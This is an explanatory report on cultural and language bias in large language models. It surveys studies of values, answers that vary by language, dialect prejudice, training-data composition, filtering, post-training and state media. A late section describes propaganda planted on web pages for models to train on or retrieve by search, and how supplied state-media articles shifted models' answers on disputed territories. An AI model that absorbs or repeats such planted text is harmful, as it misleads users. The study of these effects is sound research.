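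A preference for poor countries in selection decisions doesn't cancel out a low ranking for intelligence. Both could come from the same view of Africa as a place that needs help, and someone from Addis Ababa might object to being chosen for that reason. The studies do show, however, that models don't favour the West on every question.

### Which claims about bias hold up

The best-supported claim is that models' answers to English questions about values lean towards self-expression when nobody names a country. This held for American and Chinese models and for different wordings and tones, and the gap between the models and many populations is larger than the measured noise can explain. Models show a similar default on questions of fact. *Location Not Found* (2026) found that 32 models gave American answers about twice as often as those answers occurred in the test data.

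Survey answers may still be a poor guide to what models do for their users. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a modest match between the values models expressed in a questionnaire and the choices they made in scenarios, though people's answers and choices didn't match much better. This makes evidence from advice particularly useful. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three leading models on ten personal dilemmas, for users from ten countries, and scored 840 responses against the World Values Survey.

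On average, the models' advice was more individualist than the survey answers of the users' compatriots. The difference for Nigeria was more than twice the average. It was especially large for dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, but the models leaned the other way on questions of authority at work. For Japan, too, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, because the models relied on traditional stereotypes of the Japanese. Comparing free-form advice with survey answers takes much judgement, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the study shows that the lean isn't confined to questionnaires and that it depends on the subject.

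The evidence doesn't support more precise claims. GPT-4o's position 0.20 units from Finland doesn't show that it has Finnish values, because a change of tone can move a model twelve times that distance. Rankings of models from most to least Western are unreliable on the many questions where noise exceeds the differences between models. The claim that leading models can't accurately describe what people outside the West value is also out of date, at least for national averages.

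"Western" may be the wrong word for the models' lean. All these maps compare models with the averages of whole countries. If models mainly reflected well-educated city dwellers everywhere, their answers could also land near those of rich countries, where more people are well educated. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier work that found models' opinions closest to those of educated, wealthy and left-leaning people. If that is the main source of the lean, models might represent a farmer in Ohio as poorly as a farmer in Ghana, and the bias would partly favor a social class, not just a group of countries.

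For the argument about dominant cultures, a model's default answers matter more than what it can do on request. A woman in Accra who asks for help with a eulogy probably won't first state her nationality and ask for Ghanaian values, though her language or dialect may suggest where she lives.

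## How answers change with the language or dialect of the question

If the same model is asked in Arabic and in Japanese for a neutral article about democracy, the Arabic article will probably read more like the model's own case for democracy than the Japanese one will. This is the widest gap in *Clash of Languages*, which compared 11 models from five countries in 16 languages, including English, Thai and Swahili, on 14 topics ranging from gender and immigration to public transport.

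### How far a neutral article moves

For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers asked for ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten neutral ones, about 74,000 in all. Software turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A statistical procedure then used the 20 one-sided passages to find the weights β that best separated the two sides, and gave each neutral passage *x* the score

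*s*(*x*) = 2 / (1 + e^(−β·*x*)) − 1

Here β·*x* is the sum of the numbers in the embedding, each multiplied by its weight. A passage scores near 1 if it closely resembles the case for the position and near −1 if it resembles the case against it. For example, a β·*x* of 1.1 gives a score of about 0.5. The neutral point is the average score of the ten neutral passages. The researchers did this with three embedding programs and put the results on a common scale, where one unit is roughly a standard deviation.

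On democracy, the models' average neutral point was 0.71 units above the topic's average in Arabic and 0.96 below it in Japanese. On public transport, the Chinese passages were 1.2 units closer to the supporting side than the Portuguese ones, and the difference was in the same direction in all 11 models. But on immigration the Portuguese passages were closer to the supporting side, and on AI regulation the two languages hardly differed. Shifting every Chinese answer in one direction would therefore not correct for the differences.

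After a correction for sampling noise, changing the language typically moved the neutral point by 0.28 units, and changing the model moved it by 0.09. Changing a single word or phrase in the prompt, such as "about" to "regarding", moved it by 0.16. Language accounted for about 7 percent of all the variation in scores. Another 88 percent was variation among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, and most of that came from differences between prompts. A single article in each language would therefore provide little evidence about the effect of language or model.

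One weakness is that the method compares each neutral passage with arguments that the same model wrote in the same language. If a model wrote equivalent neutral articles in Greek and Thai but a harsher case against the position in Thai, the neutral points could still differ. People who rated passages in four of the languages broadly agreed with the scores about which topics got more favourable treatment, but they did not compare one language with another. All 11 models also received the same translated phrases, so some of the pattern they share may come from the translations.

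The researchers found no reliable match between the neutral points and values in the World Values Survey on any of the 11 topics they could compare. This is weak evidence against a match, because with 16 languages a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant by the usual test, and higher after correcting for 11 tests.

### Chinese and English answers

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) reported a more regular difference in psychological tests of OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In Chinese, the models put more weight on group goals and explained events more by their context, while in English they put more weight on individual goals and reasoned more from general rules. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a practical example from the study. When GPT had to choose a slogan for an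 insurance company, it leaned towards "Your family's future" in Chinese and "Your future" in English.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to reproduce the result with eight models and 30 to 60 items per experiment, compared with 4 to 12 per task in the original. Language had no overall effect in any of their four main experiments, though it changed some models' answers on particular tasks. The replication was not exact, because Lu and colleagues had not released their test items. Sun and Wang also made the models give reasons for their answers, and in one experiment told them to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. That instruction could have hidden an effect of language, because in the original study, according to MIT Sloan, telling the models in English to play a Chinese person shifted their answers towards Chinese patterns.

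A third study, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), found mixed results. Models prompted in Chinese put slightly more weight on collective explanations of behaviour, as research on people would predict. But English prompts led to more detailed descriptions of backgrounds, the opposite of what that research predicts. Together, the three studies support the claim that Chinese and English prompts can produce different answers, but not that Chinese prompts always make a model's answers more collectivist. This is consistent with *Clash of Languages*, which found that the effect of a language depends on the topic.

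### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

A match with public opinion did appear when Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked about a single conflict in far more languages. He had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. One pair concerned Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. The pro-Russian statement was that Russia's historical ties to the peninsula give it a legitimate claim, and the pro-Ukrainian one was that Ukraine's internationally recognized borders do. For each language he calculated

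balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance is a model's average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus its average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, both out of 100, so a negative balance favours Ukraine. The average across the three models was negative in every language: −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Someone who asks in Russian therefore still gets answers that favour Ukraine's account over the Kremlin's, but less firmly than someone who asks in Ukrainian.

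Chupilkin then gave each country the average balance of its official languages. Across 35 countries, this correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who view Russia favourably. Among 41 donor countries, those with more pro-Ukrainian balances had given more aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71). With only 16 languages, *Clash of Languages* could easily have missed a correlation of 0.57, so the two studies don't contradict each other. They also compared different things, since views of Russia bear directly on this war, while broad survey values may be a poor guide to how a model writes on a given topic.

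Chupilkin suggests that wartime messages in many languages entered the training data, but he did not trace any. For languages with little digital text, another possible explanation is that the model understands the language poorly and so gives less decided answers. If its answers move from a 20–80 split to 35–65, its balance changes from −60 to −30, which looks like a shift towards Russia but may only be uncertainty. This could help explain why Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, had the balance closest to zero, at −27. It is a poor explanation for the results in Russian and Mandarin, which have plenty of digital text.

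A balance of zero wouldn't be neutral either, because the statements weren't equally well supported. One was that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO. The study shows that the models' judgements depend on the language of the question, but it doesn't show which language gets the fairest answer.

### Differences in facts and refusals

In the Ukraine study, the language of the question changed how strongly models agreed with contested judgements, which is a difference of framing. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) also found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English, and links this to state media in the training data. A difference of fact is something a reader could check in a reference book, such as whether an answer about the history of radio mentions Alexander Popov.

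Russians credit Alexander Popov with inventing radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. The models named Popov in 85 percent of answers in Russian but only 48 percent in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China centuries before Gutenberg, in 98 percent of answers in Chinese and 79 percent in others. But they named the Wright brothers and Newton in nearly every answer in any language. Answers in Russian or Chinese therefore usually included both the local candidate and the internationally famous one, while answers in English were more likely to omit the Russian or Chinese candidate.

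An answer can leave out Popov without saying anything false. Guey and colleagues also found that only 4.6 percent of answers presented one inventor as settled fact without naming a rival. The share was 11.2 percent when the question named nobody and 3.1 percent when it named two candidates, which favours people who already know there is a dispute. The written record has similar gaps. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) found that Wikipedia's language editions shared only 2 of 119 citations on a battle of 1330 between Wallachia and Hungary.

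People can also disagree about whether answers differ in fact or in framing. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English, and several Western models scored worse in Chinese. The test treats Taiwan's sovereignty as a fact, so a lower score shows that a model's position changed with the language, but someone who accepts Beijing's claim would not call that change an error.

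Refusals can make these comparisons misleading. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language of south-eastern Switzerland with few speakers. A model from the French company Mistral voted yes on 17 percent of the questions in German and 82 percent of those it answered in Romansh. But it refused to answer 42 percent of the Romansh questions. Counting each refusal as a no would lower the yes share to about 48 percent, so part of the gap came from a difference in willingness to answer.

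The form of a question can also determine whether a model takes a side. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked models about four East Asian disputes in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. One dispute was over the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. When asked open questions, the Korean model Bllossom took no clear side in 12 of 16 answers. When required to choose a country, it always chose one, and it assigned the islets to Korea in all four languages. The study put refusals, balanced accounts and irrelevant replies in one category, although a balanced account is more informative than a refusal. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the study used only one answer for each combination of model, dispute, language and question type, so its results are more useful as examples of the problem than as measurements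 of it.

### Weaker answers, and tests by native speakers

The language of a question can affect the quality of the answer even when nobody disputes the content. Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) worked with native speakers of nine Asian languages to build *Camellia*, a test of how models handle names of people, places, dishes, drinks, authors and sports clubs. They searched a public database for Indian dishes and found 253 in Hindi but only 24 in Malayalam, an Indian language with much less digital text.

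In one task, models had to pick out a name from a paragraph. The researchers inserted Asian and Western names into the same paragraphs, so a model that understood the text should have done equally well with both. In the Asian languages, accuracy differed between the two sets of names by at least 10 percentage points in 15 of 36 combinations of model and language, compared with 3 of 24 combinations in English versions of the task. The models usually did better with the Asian names, so a simple preference for the West does not explain the gaps. A shortage of text cannot fully explain them either, because one model had gaps of 19 points in Japanese and 16 in Korean, and large amounts of text exist in both languages.

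A second task tested whether models adapt to a local setting. A native speaker's post might say that the writer has to try a certain drink on a visit to Korea, with the name of the drink missing. Naous and colleagues paired every Korean name in their sample with every Western one and counted how often the model gave the Western name the higher probability:

bias score = pairs in which the Western name is more probable / all pairs

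Fifty Western names and 50 local names make 2,500 pairs, so a score of 35 percent would mean that the Western name won in 875 of them. Most scores were between 30 and 40 percent, even though only local names suited these posts. Scores were just slightly higher for posts that fitted any culture, which suggests that the models made little use of the cultural setting.

The score gives a comparison between wine and an obscure Korean drink the same weight as one between wine and *soju*, but a model writing an answer would choose one of the most probable names. The result therefore does not mean that a third of the drinks a model recommends to visitors to Korea would be Western. The method also multiplies the probabilities of a name's tokens, which tends to disadvantage names with many tokens. The four models were open-weight systems from 2024 and 2025, and better ones have appeared since.

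Native speakers can also write tests for stereotypes that foreigners might not think of. For *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), Japanese annotators wrote short dialogues, each with a biased and an unbiased reply. In one, a man called Toshiki Sato asks how to greet a white exchange student. The biased reply greets the student in English and asks whether this is their first time in Japan, although Sato has said nothing about the student's language or travels. The unbiased reply simply greets the student in Japanese.

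An American test translated into Japanese would be unlikely to contain this item, because few Americans assume that a white student must be a foreigner. A translated test covers the prejudices its original writers had in mind, and it may lose cues such as a first name that suggests a person's race to Americans but not to most Japanese readers. A model can therefore do well on it and still reproduce local stereotypes, such as those about regions or seniority.

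Nine models chose the unbiased reply in only 13 to 33 percent of the Japanese items, compared with 91 percent for people and 50 percent expected by chance. The same models mostly scored above 50 percent on three tests adapted from English. But Shiotani and colleagues kept a Japanese item only if GPT-4o chose the biased reply, and they rewrote many items until it did. The low scores therefore don't show how often models produce stereotypes in ordinary use, or how much of the gap between the tests comes from local content and how much from selecting hard items. Applying the same selection to the adapted tests would help separate these two effects.

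### Judgements about people's dialects

A model's answers about people can also depend on their dialect. Chupilkin cites a 2024 paper in *Nature*, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. In it, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and in standardized American English and asked about the people who had written them. The texts did not mention race, and some pairs had the same meaning. The models were more likely to assign low-status jobs to the writers of African American English and to convict them in hypothetical trials.

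This can harm people who don't use the model themselves. An applicant could miss out on a job because an employer used a model to sort application letters, and a test of how well the model answers questions in her dialect would not reveal that harm. The experiment used models from 2023 or earlier, so it cannot show whether current ones make the same judgements.

The Japanese test is weak evidence that developers pay less attention to prejudices of this kind. Shiotani and colleagues found that annotators often needed few revisions to make GPT-4o choose a biased reply about people's region or ethnicity, but needed more for religion and race. Unlike the American experiment, their test did not isolate the effect of dialect by giving the same message in two dialects.

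### One language, many countries

Several of these studies treat a language as a proxy for a country or culture, which can fail when countries share a language. Brazilians regard Alberto Santos-Dumont as the inventor of the aeroplane, and Guey and colleagues found that models named him in 81 percent of answers in Portuguese and 66 percent in other languages. A pupil in Lisbon or Luanda who asks in Portuguese is also more likely to read about him, although he is not a national hero in Portugal or Angola. Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal, so the "local" answer in Portuguese may often be the Brazilian one.

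The Ukraine study has the same difficulty with Spanish. Chile voted for the February 2023 United Nations resolution calling for a just peace in Ukraine, and Nicaragua voted against it. An index based on official languages gives both countries the same score, because the models received the same Spanish questions. The index could match public opinion fairly well across the world and still not distinguish a Chilean user from a Nicaraguan one.

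Switzerland has four national languages, and its German-speaking and French-speaking regions often vote differently. A model that treated language as a sign of local politics might therefore answer differently in German than in French. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the questions, while Mistral's model did so on only 50 percent. Mistral's answers shifted most in Romansh, so weak command of the language may explain the shift better than Swiss politics does.

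The patterns in *Clash of Languages* don't follow familiar cultural groups. Spanish and Russian had the neutral points that moved most similarly from topic to topic, and Hindi was closer to Swahili than to most other languages. These pairings could change with a different set of topics, but they don't support the idea that each language brings up the outlook of a civilization.

Naming a country in a prompt may affect the output more than changing the prompt's language. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested this with image generators rather than language models. When a prompt mentioned China instead of the United States, the score for acceptance of hierarchy rose by about 0.3 on average. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese changed each of the six measured values by at most 0.09 on average.

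Models sometimes guess a user's country from the language of the question. Kim and Kim asked Llama 3 questions such as "What is your country's international dialling code?" When the questions were in Chinese, 53 percent of the answers fitted China and 16 percent fitted the United States. When they were in English, 59 percent fitted the United States. The study had no British, Indian or Nigerian answers for comparison, so it could not show how often the guess would be wrong for the many people who use English outside the United States.

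## How training data and later training produce cultural bias

About 94 million people speak Hausa and 13 million speak Greek, yet the web pages that models learn from contain roughly 180 times as much Greek as Hausa. Developers inherit such gaps when they collect text. They then filter the text, train a model to predict it and teach the model how to respond. Each step can widen a gap, narrow it or add a new bias.

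### Whose text is on the web

Many training collections derive from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, list the shares of 24 languages in a snapshot from late 2025, with rough numbers of speakers. Nine of them show the range:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of the snapshot (%) |
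|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 44.8 |
| Chinese | 1,184 | 5.2 |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.19 |
| Spanish | 558 | 4.4 |
| German | 134 | 6.0 |
| Hausa | 94 | 0.003 |
| Swahili | 87 | 0.01 |
| Greek | 13 | 0.49 |
| Basque | 0.8 | 0.03 |

German has about 140 times as much text per speaker as Hindi. Basque has three times as much text as Swahili but less than a hundredth as many speakers. Websites are also unevenly spread across languages. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), 49.5 percent of websites were in English in August 2026, almost the same share as a year earlier.

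Figures for languages don't show which countries the text comes from. Spanish and Portuguese together make up more than 6 percent of the snapshot, but much of that text comes from Europe. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which material from South America averaged less than 0.2 percent.

Developers can also train models on a mix of languages that differs from the web's. English made up 89 percent of the training data for Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, according to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025). That is about twice English's share of the web, so the scarcity of other languages online can't fully explain its dominance in the training data.

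### What filters remove

Raw web pages include spam, menus and many duplicates, so developers filter them. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes two simple filters for English collections. One scores how likely a page is to be in English and drops pages below a threshold. The other keeps a page only if it contains at least two words from a list of eight, such as "the" and "with". A page that switches between English and Yoruba could fail the first filter, even though many Nigerians write that way.

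Other filters try to judge quality. A common one uses a small language model and calculates each page's perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average penalty per token)

The penalty is the same as in pretraining, −log *p*. If the small model typically gives the right token a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. Developers discard pages with perplexity above a certain value, which removes gibberish but also writing unlike the small model's training text. If that text was Wikipedia, a newspaper report from Lagos might pass, while a forum post in Nigerian Pidgin about the same event might not. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such filtering drops minority dialects and languages with little text. It also cites a 2022 finding that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources favour text from wealthy, educated and urban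 areas.

Developers can adapt filters to each language. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a large multilingual collection whose filters keep some rules fixed, such as a minimum of 50 words per page, but adjust others, such as the permitted average word length. A limit that suits English would remove a lot of ordinary Finnish text. *propella-1* (2026) still found that the collection's pages in six European languages differed considerably in how commercial they were and how much information they contained. These differences probably reflect what people publish in each language more than a fault in the filters.

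Strict filtering may also be less necessary than developers have assumed. The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggest that low-quality text harms pretraining surprisingly little. If so, developers could keep more dialect writing with little loss in model performance.

### How a majority in the text becomes the only answer

A made-up example shows how uneven text and the choice of answers combine. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size. In the first, 80 percent of people think adult children should live near their parents, and in the second 20 percent do, so half the country holds this view. But the first group writes 90 percent of the text. If everyone's writing reflects their opinion, the share of text that supports the view is

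0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A model that predicts this text well learns to support the view 74 percent of the time. If it then always gives the likeliest answer, it supports the view every time. Unequal amounts of writing raise the rate from 50 to 74 percent, and the method of choosing answers raises it from 74 to 100.

The model may still have learned that the groups differ. If a prompt contains signs of the second group, such as its dialect, the model can give the view a probability of 20 percent and answer no. The default therefore matters most when a prompt contains no such signs.

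In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, the linguist Resnik (2024) argues that harmful bias is unavoidable in a system trained this way. He compares three statements that are true of nurses in the United States: they work in healthcare, they often wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Only the first follows from what "nurse" means. The third is a poor reason to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is a nurse. Pretraining rewards a model for learning all three and gives it no way to tell them apart. Similarly, a model can learn that brides wear white without learning that this is a custom in some places and not part of what "bride" means.

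Resnik is right about pretraining. He expects post-training to achieve little, because a model can answer direct questions fairly and still judge people by their dialect, as the experiment with African American English showed. But his argument doesn't establish the direction or strength of a model's bias, and post-training can change both.

### Whether more online text means a better match

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, tested whether models represent people's values better when more online text exists in those people's language. They put 94 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo across 21 pairs of country and language, asking in the local language and telling the model to answer as a citizen of the country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least half of that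 average.

The share of websites in a language accounted for 44 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's error rates and 72 percent of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most. The link was weaker for GPT-4o, which did better than GPT-4-turbo in languages with little text but worse in some with a lot, particularly American English.

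The true link may be weaker. The researchers left out Mandarin, which has plenty of text online but had an unusually high error rate. Their definition of an error is also inconsistent: if the survey average is 8, an answer of 5 passes, but if the average is 2, an answer of 3 fails. Most languages with little online text are spoken in poorer countries, whose values tend to lie further from the models' defaults, so that distance, rather than a shortage of text, may cause some of the errors. The study makes it likely that more text helps, but it doesn't show how much adding it would improve a model.

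### English inside the model

A model calculates its answer in a series of layers. Researchers can convert the numbers from a middle layer into words as if that layer were the last. In Llama 2, this often produces English even when neither the question nor the answer is in English. For example, a model translating the French *fleur* into Chinese might have "flower" in a middle layer. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* attributes this to the large share of English in the training data and notes that going through English makes translations worse.

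Other models process languages differently. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) summarizes work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found some internal processes common to all languages and others specific to one, though English often dominated when languages competed. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, for every language it tested. Accuracy also fell when models had to work through a question in English, which should not happen if they always convert everything into English anyway.

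An English-like internal state need not carry American values either. GPT-OSS-120B could usually choose correctly between *tau* and *chacha* from a list, which it could not do if Hindi always passed through the single English word "uncle". *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) tested more directly whether cultural information survives, using a simple program to predict which of 22 countries a statement about culture concerned from the internal numbers of Gemma 2, a small Google model. The predictions were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent by chance. But the internal patterns for Japan, South Korea and Thailand overlapped with those for China, and features centred on China dominated the group. A model may therefore blur neighbouring cultures into the largest one, which English-like processing alone would not explain.

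English-like processing is a plausible cause of some mistakes in other languages. The evidence that it causes the lean in values is much thinner.

### Which countries models choose

Post-training can introduce preferences that the amount of training text would not predict. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked eight models 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life, in each of 24 languages. They named no country in the prompt and told the model to choose a place itself. They then used another model to identify the countries mentioned in the answers.

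On average, about two thirds of the answers concerned a country where the language of the question is official. In the rest, the models mentioned Japan most often, about 13,300 times, followed by the United States with 9,500 mentions and India with 3,900. Five models named Japan most often, GPT-4o-mini and Command-R named the United States most often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the two equally often. Even in English, Japan had more mentions than the United States, 2,893 to 2,028 in 10,560 answers. Japan was less prominent in answers about politics and history.

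Models mentioned a narrower range of places when they answered in languages with little web text. Answers in English mentioned an average of 157 countries or regions per model, compared with 38 for answers in Amharic. Nearly a third of the answers in Hausa named no identifiable place.

A model can choose Japan as an example without answering the way Japanese people would. When told to pick a place, it may pick one that seems distinctive and easy to describe. When *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* examined which culture the content of answers fitted best, the United States accounted for 33 percent and the United Kingdom for 27 percent. *Location Not Found* found that the American default was strong on questions about government and language but weak on leisure and culture, where models favoured the most populous country that uses the language of the question. A model that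 names Japan when asked for a country could therefore still write a eulogy for no particular person with an American outlook.

To find out when the preference for Japan arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight smaller models before and after post-training, in English only. Post-training raised mentions of Japan in all eight, from an average of 148 to 341 per 1,320 questions. Mentions of the United States rose in four models and fell in the other four, according to the paper's figures, although its text describes a rise similar to Japan's. The models failed to answer far more questions before post-training than after. Per usable answer, mentions of Japan nearly doubled, while mentions of the United States fell slightly.

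Post-training changed which places models mentioned, and the changes varied by model. Three versions of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, named China much more often afterwards, and mentions in the smallest version rose from 32 to 310. In the model from the French company Mistral, mentions of France fell from 41 to 18.

The researchers also measured how evenly the models spread their choices, using normalized entropy:

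H = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*

Here *p*ᵢ is country i's share of the mentions and *n* is the number of countries. H is 1 if a model names all of them equally often. With two countries, a 90–10 split gives 0.47. Post-training lowered the average H from 0.73 to 0.65 even though the models named more countries than before, because so many of the mentions went to a few countries.

The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, also release versions from the middle of post-training, so changes can be traced to particular stages. In one OLMo 3 model, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 after training on example answers, and to 478 after the later stages. In one OLMo 2 model, mentions of the United States rose most, from 97 to 520 and then to 566. Most of the change came from the example answers, before any training on preferences between answers. If developers use another model's output as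 examples, its bias toward certain countries could spread this way to models from many companies.

Before post-training, the models needed a prompt with sample questions and answers, which could have affected the comparison. The preferences largely remained when the researchers gave the finished OLMo models the same prompt, so the prompt is an unlikely explanation. The result may not hold for other languages or for the much larger models now in use.

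### Raters, principles and typical answers

The people who write guidelines and rate answers can add their own bias. In its GPT-4 report, quoted by Kazemi and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged that it had built and tested its safety measures "primarily in English and with a US-centric point of view". *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that models trained on human feedback especially favour the opinions of Western, educated and rich populations.

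A written principle can have a similar effect without mentioning any culture. Suppose a developer tells raters to prefer advice that respects the user's own choices. A rater who follows this will mark down a reply that tells a woman in Lagos to let her uncles settle the terms of her marriage. Many people would defend the principle, but it makes the model's advice more individualist. A developer could measure how much it contributes by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the raters were given that instruction.

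Raters might also reduce variety just by preferring answers that sound familiar. In a common method of training on ratings, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", *r* is the score an answer gets and β determines how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters give a small bonus to the more typical one, equal to α times the logarithm of its old probability. The formula then becomes

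new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, the model squares the old probabilities and rescales them, so the 74 percent from the earlier example becomes 0.74² / (0.74² + 0.26²), or 89 percent. If α is twice β, it becomes 96 percent. These figures are illustrative, and real raters may reward an unusual answer when they notice one. But the example shows that a model can lose a minority view even if no rater disapproves of it. A low temperature setting has a similar effect, but users can't fully undo this one by raising the temperature.

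### State media in the training data

Governments that control the press try to influence what people read, and much of what they publish is free to collect. *State media control influences large language models* traced how such text from China reaches models. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and another 199,000 articles from an official study app. They then searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection.

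About 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the name. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

The researchers then further pretrained Llama 2 on different kinds of Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no change. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. The original model's answer to whether China is an autocracy was yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was no and described China as a democracy, but after the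 same number of ordinary web pages it was still yes.

This is good evidence that scripted news can change a model, but Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles would probably affect a leading model less. The evidence beyond China is weaker. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken largely within their own borders, commercial models tended to be more favourable to governments in the local language than in English where the press was less free. Countries with less press freedom also differ in many other ways, so the correlation cannot establish the cause.

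Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media in web collections for 114 languages. It never exceeded about 0.6 percent of pages in English, but it made up 7.8 percent in Belarusian and 17.8 percent in Uyghur. Not all of this is propaganda, since the 6.8 percent found in Māori came entirely from outlets with editorial independence.

In the study's English data, state media outlets under editorial control grew only from about 0.14 percent of all pages in 2013 to 0.18 percent in 2025. Their share of state media pages rose much more, from 39 to 93 percent, as state media as a whole shrank from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all pages. The recent jump in that share happened mainly because independent broadcasters began blocking programs that collect their pages. The classification also counts Voice of America as controlled, following a change in 2025.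 Even so, the remaining text becomes more one-sided when reliable publishers withdraw and others don't.

### Text planted for models to find

Governments wrote most of this material for people, and *State media control influences large language models* describes the material's influence on models so far as indirect and unintentional. A campaign aimed at models could instead publish large numbers of pages that hardly anyone reads, in the hope that developers collect them for training or that chatbots find them when searching the web.

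*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, cites research finding that Russian propaganda has already put falsehoods into systems built on language models. The model's developers blocked websites linked to propaganda. They also used software to sort their Russian text into 200 topics and removed those related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people. This is drastic, because it also removes the work of independent Russian historians and what gay Russians have written about their own lives.

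Propaganda can influence a chatbot faster through search than through training, because a planted page can affect an answer as soon as the chatbot finds it. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. When they gave four models articles from a country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims. Articles in English, which governments write for foreigners, had the strongest effect. Articles from all sides made the answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate as judged against Wikipedia. The models were from 2024, and the researchers chose which articles the models read, so the test shows what could happen if propaganda dominated the search results.

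*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared how often AI systems cited news outlets with how much traffic the outlets received. It found no general preference for state-controlled media, except when questions were in a country's own language. For those questions, 16.7 percent of citations to the country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0 percent when the questions were in English. Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as English prompts did.

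Volume alone doesn't guarantee success either. Li and colleagues' case study used a collection with about 216,000 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and only 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. Yet when Chupilkin tested models in 112 languages, they favoured Ukraine's account of the war in every language, including Russian. Other reporting, and perhaps post-training, outweighed the Russian articles. Planted text is more likely to influence models on subjects, or in languages, where little other text is available. None of these studies followed a planted story from publication to a chatbot's answer, so they show that such a campaign could work but not how often one has.

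### What more local text could repair

The evidence is mixed on whether training models on more local text makes them fit local values much better, as it should if a shortage of text were the main cause of cultural bias. *DiSCo* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models matched a culture more closely when the mix of languages in their pretraining data was closer to that culture's. But *Computational Orientalism* (2026) describes a test of six models built for Indian languages, which came no closer to Indian values than Western models did. The average American survey respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of the six. *Alignment Debt* (2025) cites another study in which further training on culturally relevant data improved results by only a few percentage points and left a large gap.

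The example of the two groups helps explain why. If developers tripled the second group's share of the text from 10 to 30 percent, the rate the model learned would fall from 74 to 62 percent. But a model that always gave the most likely answer would still give the first group's answer. The default would change only once the second group supplied more than half of the text, and no one could collect enough Hausa to do that for a model used worldwide.

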